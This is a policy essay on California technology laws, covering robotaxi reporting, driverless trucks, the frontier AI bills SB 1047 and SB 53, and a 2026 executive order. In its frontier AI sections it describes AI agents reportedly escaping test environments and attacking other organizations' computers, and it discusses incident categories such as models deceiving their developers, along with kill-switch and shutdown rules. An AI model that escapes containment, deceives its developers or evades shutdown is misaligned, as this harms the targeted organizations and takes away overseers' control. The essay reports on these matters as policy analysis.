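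Assemblymember Matt Haney, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote AB 3061 to cover cars in both testing and deployment. The version the committee heard in April 2024 would have required companies to report every collision, traffic violation and disengagement, along with any incident in which a disabled passenger faced discrimination or could not use the service. The DMV would have posted the reports online within 30 days, and the public could also have filed reports. Fines could have reached $26,315 a day and about $131.6 million for a related series of violations, amounts taken from NHTSA's schedule.

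Committee staff thought the bill would help fill a gap in public information but saw a problem with its disability provision. To reliably report the incidents that provision covers, a company would need to know which passengers were disabled, and it could face large fines for missing an incident.

The Teamsters (2024), a union that represents many truck drivers, campaigned for AB 3061 along with two other bills. SB 915 would have required companies to get local approval before starting a robotaxi service, and AB 2286 would have required a trained human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. Firefighters, trial lawyers, taxi drivers, San Francisco's transportation authority and the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog also supported AB 3061. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association opposed it, and according to the committee's analysis, opponents considered the bill "unworkable and duplicative".

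### Nine votes and a veto

The bill easily won all nine recorded votes listed in LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Two Assembly policy committees approved it 12–1 and 10–1, the Assembly Appropriations Committee 12–3, and the full Assembly 61–3 on May 22. In the Senate, the transportation committee approved it 11–2. The appropriations committee placed it on the suspense file on August 12 and voted 5–2 three days later to release it with amendments. The Senate passed it 31–7 on August 27, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 65–4 the next day.

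The bill had become much weaker by then. CalMatters' *AB 3061* (2024), which reproduces the official digest of the final text, lists no fines and no disability reports. Companies would have reported collisions and disengagements at least once a year, with quarterly summaries of miles driven, stranded vehicles and certain traffic violations. The DMV would not have begun publishing reports until January 2028, and it would first have removed whatever the manufacturers identified as trade secrets. Until then, state and local transportation authorities could have asked for the reports.

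Newsom vetoed the bill on September 27, 2024, two days before he vetoed the frontier AI bill SB 1047. In his veto message, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), he supported the bill's intent but called its timeline "infeasible" for the DMV, since reports would begin on July 31, 2025. He also wrote that draft DMV rules, then open for public comment, would address many of the same concerns. Any future bill, he wrote, should build on those rules without duplicating them.

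Both chambers had passed the bill by veto-proof majorities, but the legislature was already in its final recess and has not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

The objection to the timeline has some merit, since the DMV did not adopt its own reporting rules until nearly nine months after the bill's starting date. But a simple amendment could have moved that date, and the expensive part, a public website of machine-readable reports, was not due until 2028. Newsom's message mentions the duty to publish within 90 days but not its later start.

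### The truck bills and the bill he signed

Newsom had made a similar argument a year earlier when he vetoed AB 316, a bill by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters sponsored the bill and highway safety advocates supported it, while driverless technology companies and business groups opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Newsom wrote in his veto message that existing regulation "presently and sufficiently governs" the technology. He also cited the DMV's power to suspend or revoke permits, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*.

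At that time, the existing regulation banned heavy self-driving trucks from public roads, so the bill's main requirement would have had no immediate effect. But the DMV could lift the ban itself, and less than a year later it released draft rules to do so, one day after the legislature passed AB 2286, a nearly identical bill (Heavy Duty Trucking).

AB 2286 also contained transparency provisions. It would have required truck makers to report, within ten days, collisions that caused injury or property damage, according to Safety+Health's *California governor again vetoes bill banning large driverless trucks* (2024). It would also have required the DMV to study the trucks' effects on safety and employment and report to the legislature, according to *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024) from CARB, the state's air regulator.

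Newsom vetoed AB 2286 on the same day as AB 3061. He wrote that 35 jurisdictions had authorized testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that only California actively prohibited them. He also wrote that his office had offered several rounds of amendments, which the bill's supporters had not accepted. More reporting could not settle this dispute, which was about jobs and whether the trucks should operate without people.

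The same day, he signed AB 1777, by Assemblymember Philip Ting (Governor of California, 2024). It allows police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and emergency officials to order driverless cars out of an area. The April version of the bill would have made companies liable for traffic infractions. Under the final law, the notice goes to the company and the DMV, and the DMV's rules set no fine for it.

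AB 1777 may have been easier to sign because it gave the DMV more time. Police could not issue the notices until July 1, 2026, eleven months after AB 3061's reports would have started. The bill also gave the department new tools without setting a schedule for publishing data. The third Teamsters bill, SB 915, never reached the governor.

### The rules that took the bill's place

The DMV took 20 months to turn its draft into binding rules. It opened a formal comment period in April 2025, revised the text in December 2025 and January 2026, and adopted the rules on April 28, 2026. The rules require companies to report on their deployed cars, which closed the main gap identified in AB 3061.

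| Subject | AB 3061, April 2024 | AB 3061, final text | DMV rules for deployed cars, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Each one | Each one in autonomous mode | Full copy of the federal crash report |
| Disengagements | Each one | Each one | System failures only |
| Traffic violations | Each one | Quarterly summary of certain violations | Police notices, usually within 72 hours |
| Miles driven | No separate duty | Quarterly | Quarterly |
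| Publication | Within 30 days | Within 90 days, from 2028 | No duty in the reporting sections |
| Penalties | Large fines | No fines listed | Restriction, suspension or loss of permit |

In some respects, the rules go further than the bill. A manufacturer seeking a permit must submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its vehicles are safe enough, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. NHTSA has only encouraged companies to submit voluntary safety assessments, which Covington describes as mostly high-level. The DMV can also demand information about a particular incident, including sensor data and video.

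California's new rules replace disengagement reports with a narrower measure, which commenters had requested partly to avoid burdensome reporting. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the old reports mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with real failures. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which reports more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, cautions that the disengagement data are not designed for comparing companies. The narrower measure makes sense for a test car with a driver, but a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so it will produce few such reports. Companies must report hard braking only during testing, so for deployed robotaxis the DMV will mostly learn about crashes, stranded cars and police notices, and much less about near misses.

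California's crash reporting depends on the federal order. According to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies must give the department the full federal report, which should include details that they keep out of NHTSA's public data. If NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 requirements continue to apply in California, but if NHTSA revises it, companies file the revised equivalent. So a weaker federal order would apparently weaken California's reporting too, and the state has already adopted the looser 2025 version.

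The biggest loss is the public's right to eventually see the reports, which AB 3061 would have granted even in its weakened form. Under the rules, the DMV may publish them, as it did for years with disengagement reports, but the reporting sections don't require it to. Researchers can file public records requests, which companies can resist. In 2022 a Sacramento judge let Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, keep parts of its DMV permit file from the public as trade secrets.

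The department's director, Steve Gordon, said the rules would enhance "public safety and transparency" (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). The rules do increase transparency for the department itself.

### Draft rules as a promise

Newsom's veto of AB 2286 relied on specific safeguards in the DMV's 2024 draft rules, at least one of which is not in the final rules. He wrote that the draft would confine heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more. The final rules exclude them only from local roads with limits of 25 or less, with exceptions for direct routes to depots and similar sites. The DMV made other changes after manufacturers complained, including dropping a requirement to list every specific route. Because agencies use comment periods to revise their drafts, a draft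 is a poor substitute for a statute.

Manufacturers liked the new rules better than they had liked the bills. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association praised a "clear, workable path" to testing and deployment, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, told ABC7 News that it was encouraged (*Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026). By August, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak were among the first companies approved to test heavy trucks in the state (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026).

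The union's California leaders called the decision "reckless" (Teamsters (2026)) and sued in August. They argue that the DMV avoided a required economic study by using a process meant for rules with costs or benefits below $50 million in the first year. According to the Teamsters (2026), the department claimed that autonomous heavy vehicles would not eliminate a single job. The union wants the court to order the truck rules repealed. The suit could leave the next governor to balance labor's concerns against a priority of the tech industry (DiFeliciantonio (2026)). Xavier Becerra, then a candidate to succeed Newsom, had promised to reverse the rules if elected.

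A new administration can rewrite agency rules through another rulemaking, without a vote in the legislature, which weakens the claim that rules make a statute unnecessary. This applies to the reporting duties as much as to the truck rules. The state also does not have to choose only one. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) explains that the department has power to write these rules because a 2012 law, SB 1298, told it to. A reporting statute could have set a minimum and left the technical details to the department, and AB 3061's final text expressly allowed the DMV to add requirements.

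Some legislators still wanted a statute in 2026. A week before the DMV adopted its rules, the Senate Judiciary Committee considered a bill by Senator Dave Cortese that covered remote assistants, emergency procedures and data management and included civil penalties (Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026)).

### The Waymo restriction

The DMV's treatment of Waymo seems to best support Newsom's confidence in the department. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another appeared to try to get past Highway Patrol officers holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The department concluded that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". It had already imposed restrictions after similar construction-zone incidents in May, according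 to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026).

The rules let the DMV act on such a finding at once. The company can ask for a hearing, which must follow within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force until the company satisfies the department that it has fixed the problem. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and that it suspended freeway service in its other markets too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's order applied only in California.

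A reporting bill could not have produced such a quick and precise response. Legislators would have needed months to write a freeway ban, and a statute would have been harder to lift. The restriction also fits the division of authority between the federal government and the states, because California limited where the cars could drive and did not try to dictate changes to their software.

This case is weaker evidence that the public does not need reports. A motorist's video of the Interstate 280 incident had spread on social media, but the department did not announce its order until November 17, six days after it took effect. An agency with strong powers can protect people without telling them much, but outsiders who cannot see the incident data have no good way to judge whether the agency acted too late or too harshly.

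### Federal bills to override state rules

Congress considered preempting state rules on self-driving cars well before it considered preempting AI laws in general. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017. It would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems, but let them keep control of licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law. A state requirement to report crashes might well have survived such a law, but a permit that depended on the DMV's judgment of a safety case would have been much more vulnerable.

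A Senate committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, the following month. Several Democratic senators held it up over weak safety requirements and arbitration clauses that could keep injured people out of court, and its sponsors failed to attach it to a spending bill at the end of 2018. As with federal privacy bills, a dispute over lawsuits helped stop a bill that most of the industry wanted. Both self-driving bills excluded trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, as the Teamsters had urged.

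Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, reintroduced versions of the SELF DRIVE Act in 2020 and 2021 without success. In 2025 Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, proposed the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which would override state requirements for a human on board driverless trucks in interstate commerce. It would preempt a law like AB 2286, which Newsom did not sign. Latta's 2026 version of the SELF DRIVE Act added a federal safety case requirement to preemption. None of these bills had displaced California's permit system by November 2026, when the DMV used it against Waymo.

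## California's frontier AI bills: the 2024 veto and the 2025 law

On September 29, 2024, two days after he vetoed the robotaxi reporting bill, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have subjected developers of the largest AI models to yearly audits and to lawsuits over catastrophes. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires the same kind of company to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat whose San Francisco district is home to the most prominent AI companies, wrote both bills. Because the author, governor and subject stayed the same, comparing the two bills is the nearest thing to an experiment on frontier AI bills. The comparison is flawed because nearly everything else changed between them.

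### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these at a cost above $10 million.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the text that reached the governor, would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the attorney general the full one on request. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500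 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

The vetoed bill would have required the developer to have an outside auditor check its compliance every year from 2026 and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, including any in which a model acted on its own in a way that made a critical harm more likely.

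SB 1047 was only partly a transparency bill. Its ban on risky releases and its shutdown requirement, which the press called a "kill switch", would have controlled what developers could do. Despite the nickname, the shutdown requirement would have covered only training runs and copies under the developer's control, so a company that had published its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model, would not have had to disable other people's copies.

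The attorney general could have sued for damages and for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for later violations. Courts would have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care partly by comparing its protocol with those of similar companies, so a weak protocol would have increased a company's legal risk after a disaster.

### The August amendments

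Earlier versions of the bill were harsher. The July 2024 version would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would write safety guidance, and required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. It would also have let the state sue for large penalties before anyone was harmed.

Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, objected to all of this in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for a state office to know which precautions work. It wanted a law that required companies to publish a protocol and be honest about it, and that held them liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

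The committee released the bill from its suspense file on August 15 with amendments that removed the Frontier Model Division, moved some of its powers to an existing agency, and limited penalties mostly to violations that caused or imminently threatened harm. The amendments also adopted Anthropic's suggestion that courts consider the quality of the protocol. But the bill kept the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and a rule requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could be training models the bill covered. The final text also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations on which models the bill would cover.

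Anthropic's position on SB 1047, as stated in its letters, fell between support and opposition, though some accounts of the fight call it a supporter and others an opponent. In July it wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form" and promised its support only if the committee made every change it had asked for. On August 21, after the amendments, it wrote to Newsom but did not ask him to sign the bill. It told him that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this and that some provisions still worried it.

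### Supporters, opponents and votes

Other large developers were more hostile. Google and Meta raised concerns in letters to Wiener, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. OpenAI thought that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create legal uncertainty. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and asked for a veto.

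Newsom also heard objections from fellow Democrats. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) said the August amendments had improved the bill but still found "substantial problems" with its basic design. Nancy Pelosi opposed it too.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk, who owned an AI company.

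The Assembly passed SB 1047 by a vote of 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. Unlike AB 3061, the robotaxi bill, SB 1047 fell six votes short of a veto-proof two-thirds majority in the Assembly, so Newsom would have risked little by vetoing it even in a state where overrides were common.

### The veto message

In his 2024 veto message, Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

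Newsom rejected the broader arguments against the bill. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He also pointed to guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was preparing.

Newsom's argument about size has some force, since a specialized biology model can be dangerous without being large. But a law that also covered dangerous small models would have regulated more companies, including the startups that many of the bill's opponents had said they were trying to protect. The message also doesn't mention the provisions that developers had fought hardest, liability and the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred. Either Newsom's objections differed from the industry's or he left some of them out of the message.

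### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop guardrails for frontier models. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

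The group published a draft in March 2025. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), its main suggestions were that legislators make companies disclose risks and vulnerabilities, establish independent evaluation of models, protect whistleblowers, and consider a system for telling the government about harmful models. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), followed in June.

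SB 53 adopted three of these suggestions. It requires disclosure, protects some whistleblowers and sets up an incident-reporting system rather than only considering one. It also requires large companies to describe how, and how much, they use outside evaluators, but a company that uses none can comply by saying so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) credits the law with adopting "key elements" of the group's report.

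### What SB 53 requires

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May. He added the transparency duties in July, after the working group's final report.

The signed law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

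The 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they test for and reduce catastrophic risk, protect unreleased models from theft, and handle risks from using models inside the company. Catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

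Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller company's report needs little beyond the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models.

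Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can also file reports but cannot read the companies' reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an anonymized summary each year. These summaries will give the public less information than the individual collision reports promised by the robotaxi bill.

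The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

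Only the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from developers that break the transparency rules. A large developer can be penalized for not following its own framework, so its voluntary promises become enforceable once it publishes them. It can still weaken those promises later if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

### What Wiener gave up

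The largest cuts came in amendments of September 5, 2025, a week before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists these changes in its analysis and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

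| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, before September 5 | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold for the main duties | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute | $100 million in revenue, besides compute | $500 million in revenue, besides compute |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
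| Whistleblowers covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Suit for damages after a catastrophe | By the attorney general | No new provision | No new provision |

A less conspicuous but important change in the September amendments narrowed several kinds of critical safety incident to cases that cause harm. Under the signed law, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it as a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt. If a model escapes a test and breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer has to report it only if it fits another category, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047's definition did not depend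 on injury.

The Assembly passed the amended bill with 59 votes, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, and the Senate approved the changes 29–8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Both totals exceeded two-thirds.

### Four explanations for the different result

The most obvious explanation for SB 53's success is that it requires much less than SB 1047 did. The committee called its approach "very light-touch", and the law dropped everything that let the state stop a release or recover damages for a disaster. SB 53 also does not address Newsom's main written objection to SB 1047, which was that it overlooked small but dangerous models. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and then narrows coverage further by revenue, so it excludes those models even more completely. This is defensible because a badly drawn threshold does less damage in a disclosure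 law than in a liability law, and because SB 53 has the Department of Technology recommend updates to its definitions every year. Still, if the size threshold had been the reason for the SB 1047 veto, SB 53 should have had trouble too. The difference in how much the two bills required fits the outcomes better.

But light duties do not guarantee a signature, as Newsom's veto of the weakened AB 3061 had shown.

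The working group gave Newsom the evidence he had said was missing. Support from scientists had not been enough in 2024, when Hinton and Bengio backed SB 1047, so it probably mattered that he had chosen these experts himself. That let him sign SB 53 as the product of his own process. The legislature tied the law to the group by praising its principles in the text. But legislators dropped audits even though the group had favored independent evaluation, so its influence on the law's content was more limited.

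Company positions also changed. Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The committee cautioned that some positions might predate the latest changes to the bill.

Much of this shift seems to have come from changes in the bill. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic had asked for a 15-day reporting deadline, no new regulator, no identity checks by cloud companies, whistleblower rules limited to employees, and enforcement focused on whether companies published a protocol and told the truth about it. SB 53 meets all of these requests. It omits the other half of Anthropic's proposal, which would have made companies share liability when a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe,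 so on that point the law is weaker than what a company it regulates had offered to accept.

When Newsom signed SB 53, he argued for California's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", in a statement quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Congress had not passed such a framework in 2024 either, as his veto message acknowledged, but the administration in Washington had since changed. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, which made it harder to argue that California should wait for federal experts. The new administration also gave a Democratic governor with national ambitions a reason to be seen acting. This may explain why he wanted to sign some frontier AI bill in 2025, but it does little to explain which one he signed.

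These four changes happened within the same year, and some of them caused others. The weaker duties won Anthropic's support, and the experts' report shaped those duties. Comparing two bills is not enough to establish which change was decisive, or whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 if it had kept its audit requirement.

### The workplace bill

Two later pairs of bills help a little because some features stayed the same within each pair. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, which he called the No Robo Bosses Act, dealt with software that helps employers hire, discipline and fire people. It would have required employers to give workers written notice at least 30 days before using such software in decisions about them, and prohibited employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire anyone.

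Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated employers' use of automated decision systems, in October 2025. He agreed that such systems could harm workers but considered the bill's notice requirement unfocused because it would apply even to harmless tools. He also wanted to see first how well new rules from the state's privacy agency worked. He had similarly pointed to the DMV's draft rules when he vetoed AB 3061.

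McNerney returned in 2026 with SB 947. As introduced, the bill kept the requirement for human judgment in firing and discipline, but replaced the general advance notice with notice tied to decisions in which the employer had relied on software. Newsom signed it that September. The governor's office's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presented the year's worker protections as the first of their kind in the country.

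No expert panel reported on workplace software between the two bills, and no federal law covered the subject before or after. The best explanation is therefore the narrower notice, or perhaps the public's growing alarm about AI in the summer of 2026. The result is mixed for transparency advocates because Newsom objected to the disclosure.

### The children's chatbot bill and the ballot initiative

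AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conversations, among other things. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, because he thought the restrictions were broad enough to amount to a ban on minors using conversational AI. He promised to work on another bill in 2026.

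That day he signed SB 243, a less restrictive chatbot law. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human where users could be misled, remind users they know are minors to take breaks, and maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also lets injured users sue, so he was willing to sign a bill that allowed private lawsuits.

Supporters of AB 1064 could also turn to a ballot initiative. Californians can put a proposed law on the ballot by collecting enough signatures, and the governor cannot veto it. Legislators usually cannot amend it later without voter approval, unless the measure allows them to. Sponsors can withdraw an initiative before it qualifies for the ballot, so they can use it to bargain with legislators. California got its 2018 privacy law this way. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, gathered the signatures for a strict privacy initiative,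 then withdrew it when legislators passed a compromise.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had backed AB 1064, filed an initiative on children and AI within weeks of the veto. OpenAI responded with a competing measure, and in January 2026 the two merged their proposals. Critics objected that the joint measure gave families too little power to sue. The partners then turned to the legislature, and the measure did not appear on the November 2026 ballot.

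Newsom signed SB 1119 in 2026. It has a private right of action like the one in AB 1064, which he had vetoed, and in that respect it was no weaker. The SB 53 pattern, in which a bill survives by dropping most of its enforcement, therefore does not hold for every vetoed bill and its successor. The initiative probably helped by giving OpenAI a reason to negotiate and legislators a reason to finish a bill. Other pressures included Newsom's earlier commitment to a successor bill and parents' lawsuits against chatbot companies over their children's suicides.

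### Vetoes and second attempts

| Vetoed bill | Newsom's main stated objection | Next attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316, driverless trucks (2023) | Existing regulation was enough | AB 2286, nearly identical | Vetoed, 2024 |
| AB 3048, privacy opt-out signals (2024) | Mandate on mobile operating systems | AB 566, browsers only | Signed, 2025 |
| SB 1047, frontier AI (2024) | Covered models by size, not risk | SB 53, mostly disclosure | Signed, 2025 |
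| SB 7, workplace AI (2025) | Notice requirement too broad | SB 947, with narrower notice | Signed, 2026 |
| AB 1064, children's chatbots (2025) | Could amount to a ban for minors | SB 1119, with private lawsuits | Signed, 2026 |

In four of these five pairs, the veto delayed a law by about a year. The exception is the truck bill, which returned with its central requirement unchanged. A California sponsor can therefore treat a veto message as the start of a negotiation, although the governor may not state in it the changes he wants. Lowenthal got AB 566 signed by fixing the problem Newsom had identified in AB 3048, while Wiener got SB 53 signed by giving up provisions that Newsom had not mentioned in his veto message.

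These pairs make the governor look somewhat better than they should, because they exclude bills that nobody reintroduced. They also don't show whether the lost provisions were worth having. Newsom soon provided some evidence on that question for the frontier AI bill.

### The September 2026 order

On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It told the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by November 16 and to consider four in particular:

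- placing independent evaluators inside large developers' labs
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of their models

SB 1047 had contained a kill switch and yearly outside audits, and SB 53's narrow definition of an incident dated from the previous September.

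The order followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and attacked other organizations' computers. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, connects Newsom's change of position to public alarm over those incidents. AI companies had also changed their positions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for third-party monitoring and slower AI development, and both Anthropic and OpenAI said they would accept such monitoring.

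An executive order can direct state agencies, but only a law can require private companies to have a kill switch. The order's other deadlines concerned two bills Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813 creates a system for certifying organizations that evaluate AI for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. Neither bill requires developers to hire an evaluator or auditor. The agency must publish its criteria for evaluators by May 2027 and finish its work on the registry's initial requirements by December 2027. Both deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

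The agency's recommendations went further than the order had asked. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

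On December 1 Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws the legislature had not yet passed. Four lawmakers had drafted bills from the recommendations, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). A special session would let such laws take effect sooner, but a new legislature takes office on December 7, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to call one. He has called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" and said he wants independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority written into law.

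## Disclosure rules for generative AI in California and New York

Newsom signed AB 2013 on September 28, 2024, the day after he vetoed the robotaxi reporting bill and the day before he vetoed SB 1047. It requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, to publish a summary of the data they used to train it. New York's A3411 would have required much less, only that generative AI systems display a notice that their output may be inaccurate, which ChatGPT already does. Both bills passed almost unanimously, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed New York's in November 2026.

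### How objections reshaped AB 2013

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, introduced the bill in January 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), the case for the bill was that Californians could not find out which data had trained which product, so they could not make informed choices when they bought AI tools or gave them sensitive information.

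According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), early revisions expanded the bill to cover personal and consumer information, changes made to the datasets, and statistics about them. The privacy committee considered these requirements modest.

Opponents doubted that developers could produce the disclosures, called key terms vague, and argued that the bill did too little to protect trade secrets. Committee amendments narrowed the definition of artificial intelligence and replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". The second change probably did the most to determine what the public can now read.

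The Assembly passed the bill 56–8 on May 20, according to Tech Policy Press. By then opponents were arguing that revealing training data could hurt competition, and they objected to the phrase "but not limited to", which left the list of required topics open. The Senate's version let developers give the number of data points as a general range and exempted more systems, such as those that operate aircraft. The phrase stayed in and became a problem for the state in court two years later.

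*California’s Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*, published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, quotes a supporter responding to the trade-secret objection. The supporter asked why, if the data were so secret, the industry insisted on "loudly announcing every single licensing deal". That is a fair reply about licensed data, but it doesn't cover how a company chooses and filters public sources.

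More organizations opposed the bill in the Senate. They wanted the duty limited to high-risk AI, and they complained that "artificial intelligence system or service" could mean almost anything. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024) shows that in June the bill still covered AI systems in general. In August, legislators limited it to generative AI, but never to high-risk uses.

Shen and colleagues also report that the August changes put the duty on a system's original developer, even if someone else later modifies it. However, the enacted law's definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A company that fine-tunes another firm's model and offers it to Californians may therefore have to provide its own summary.

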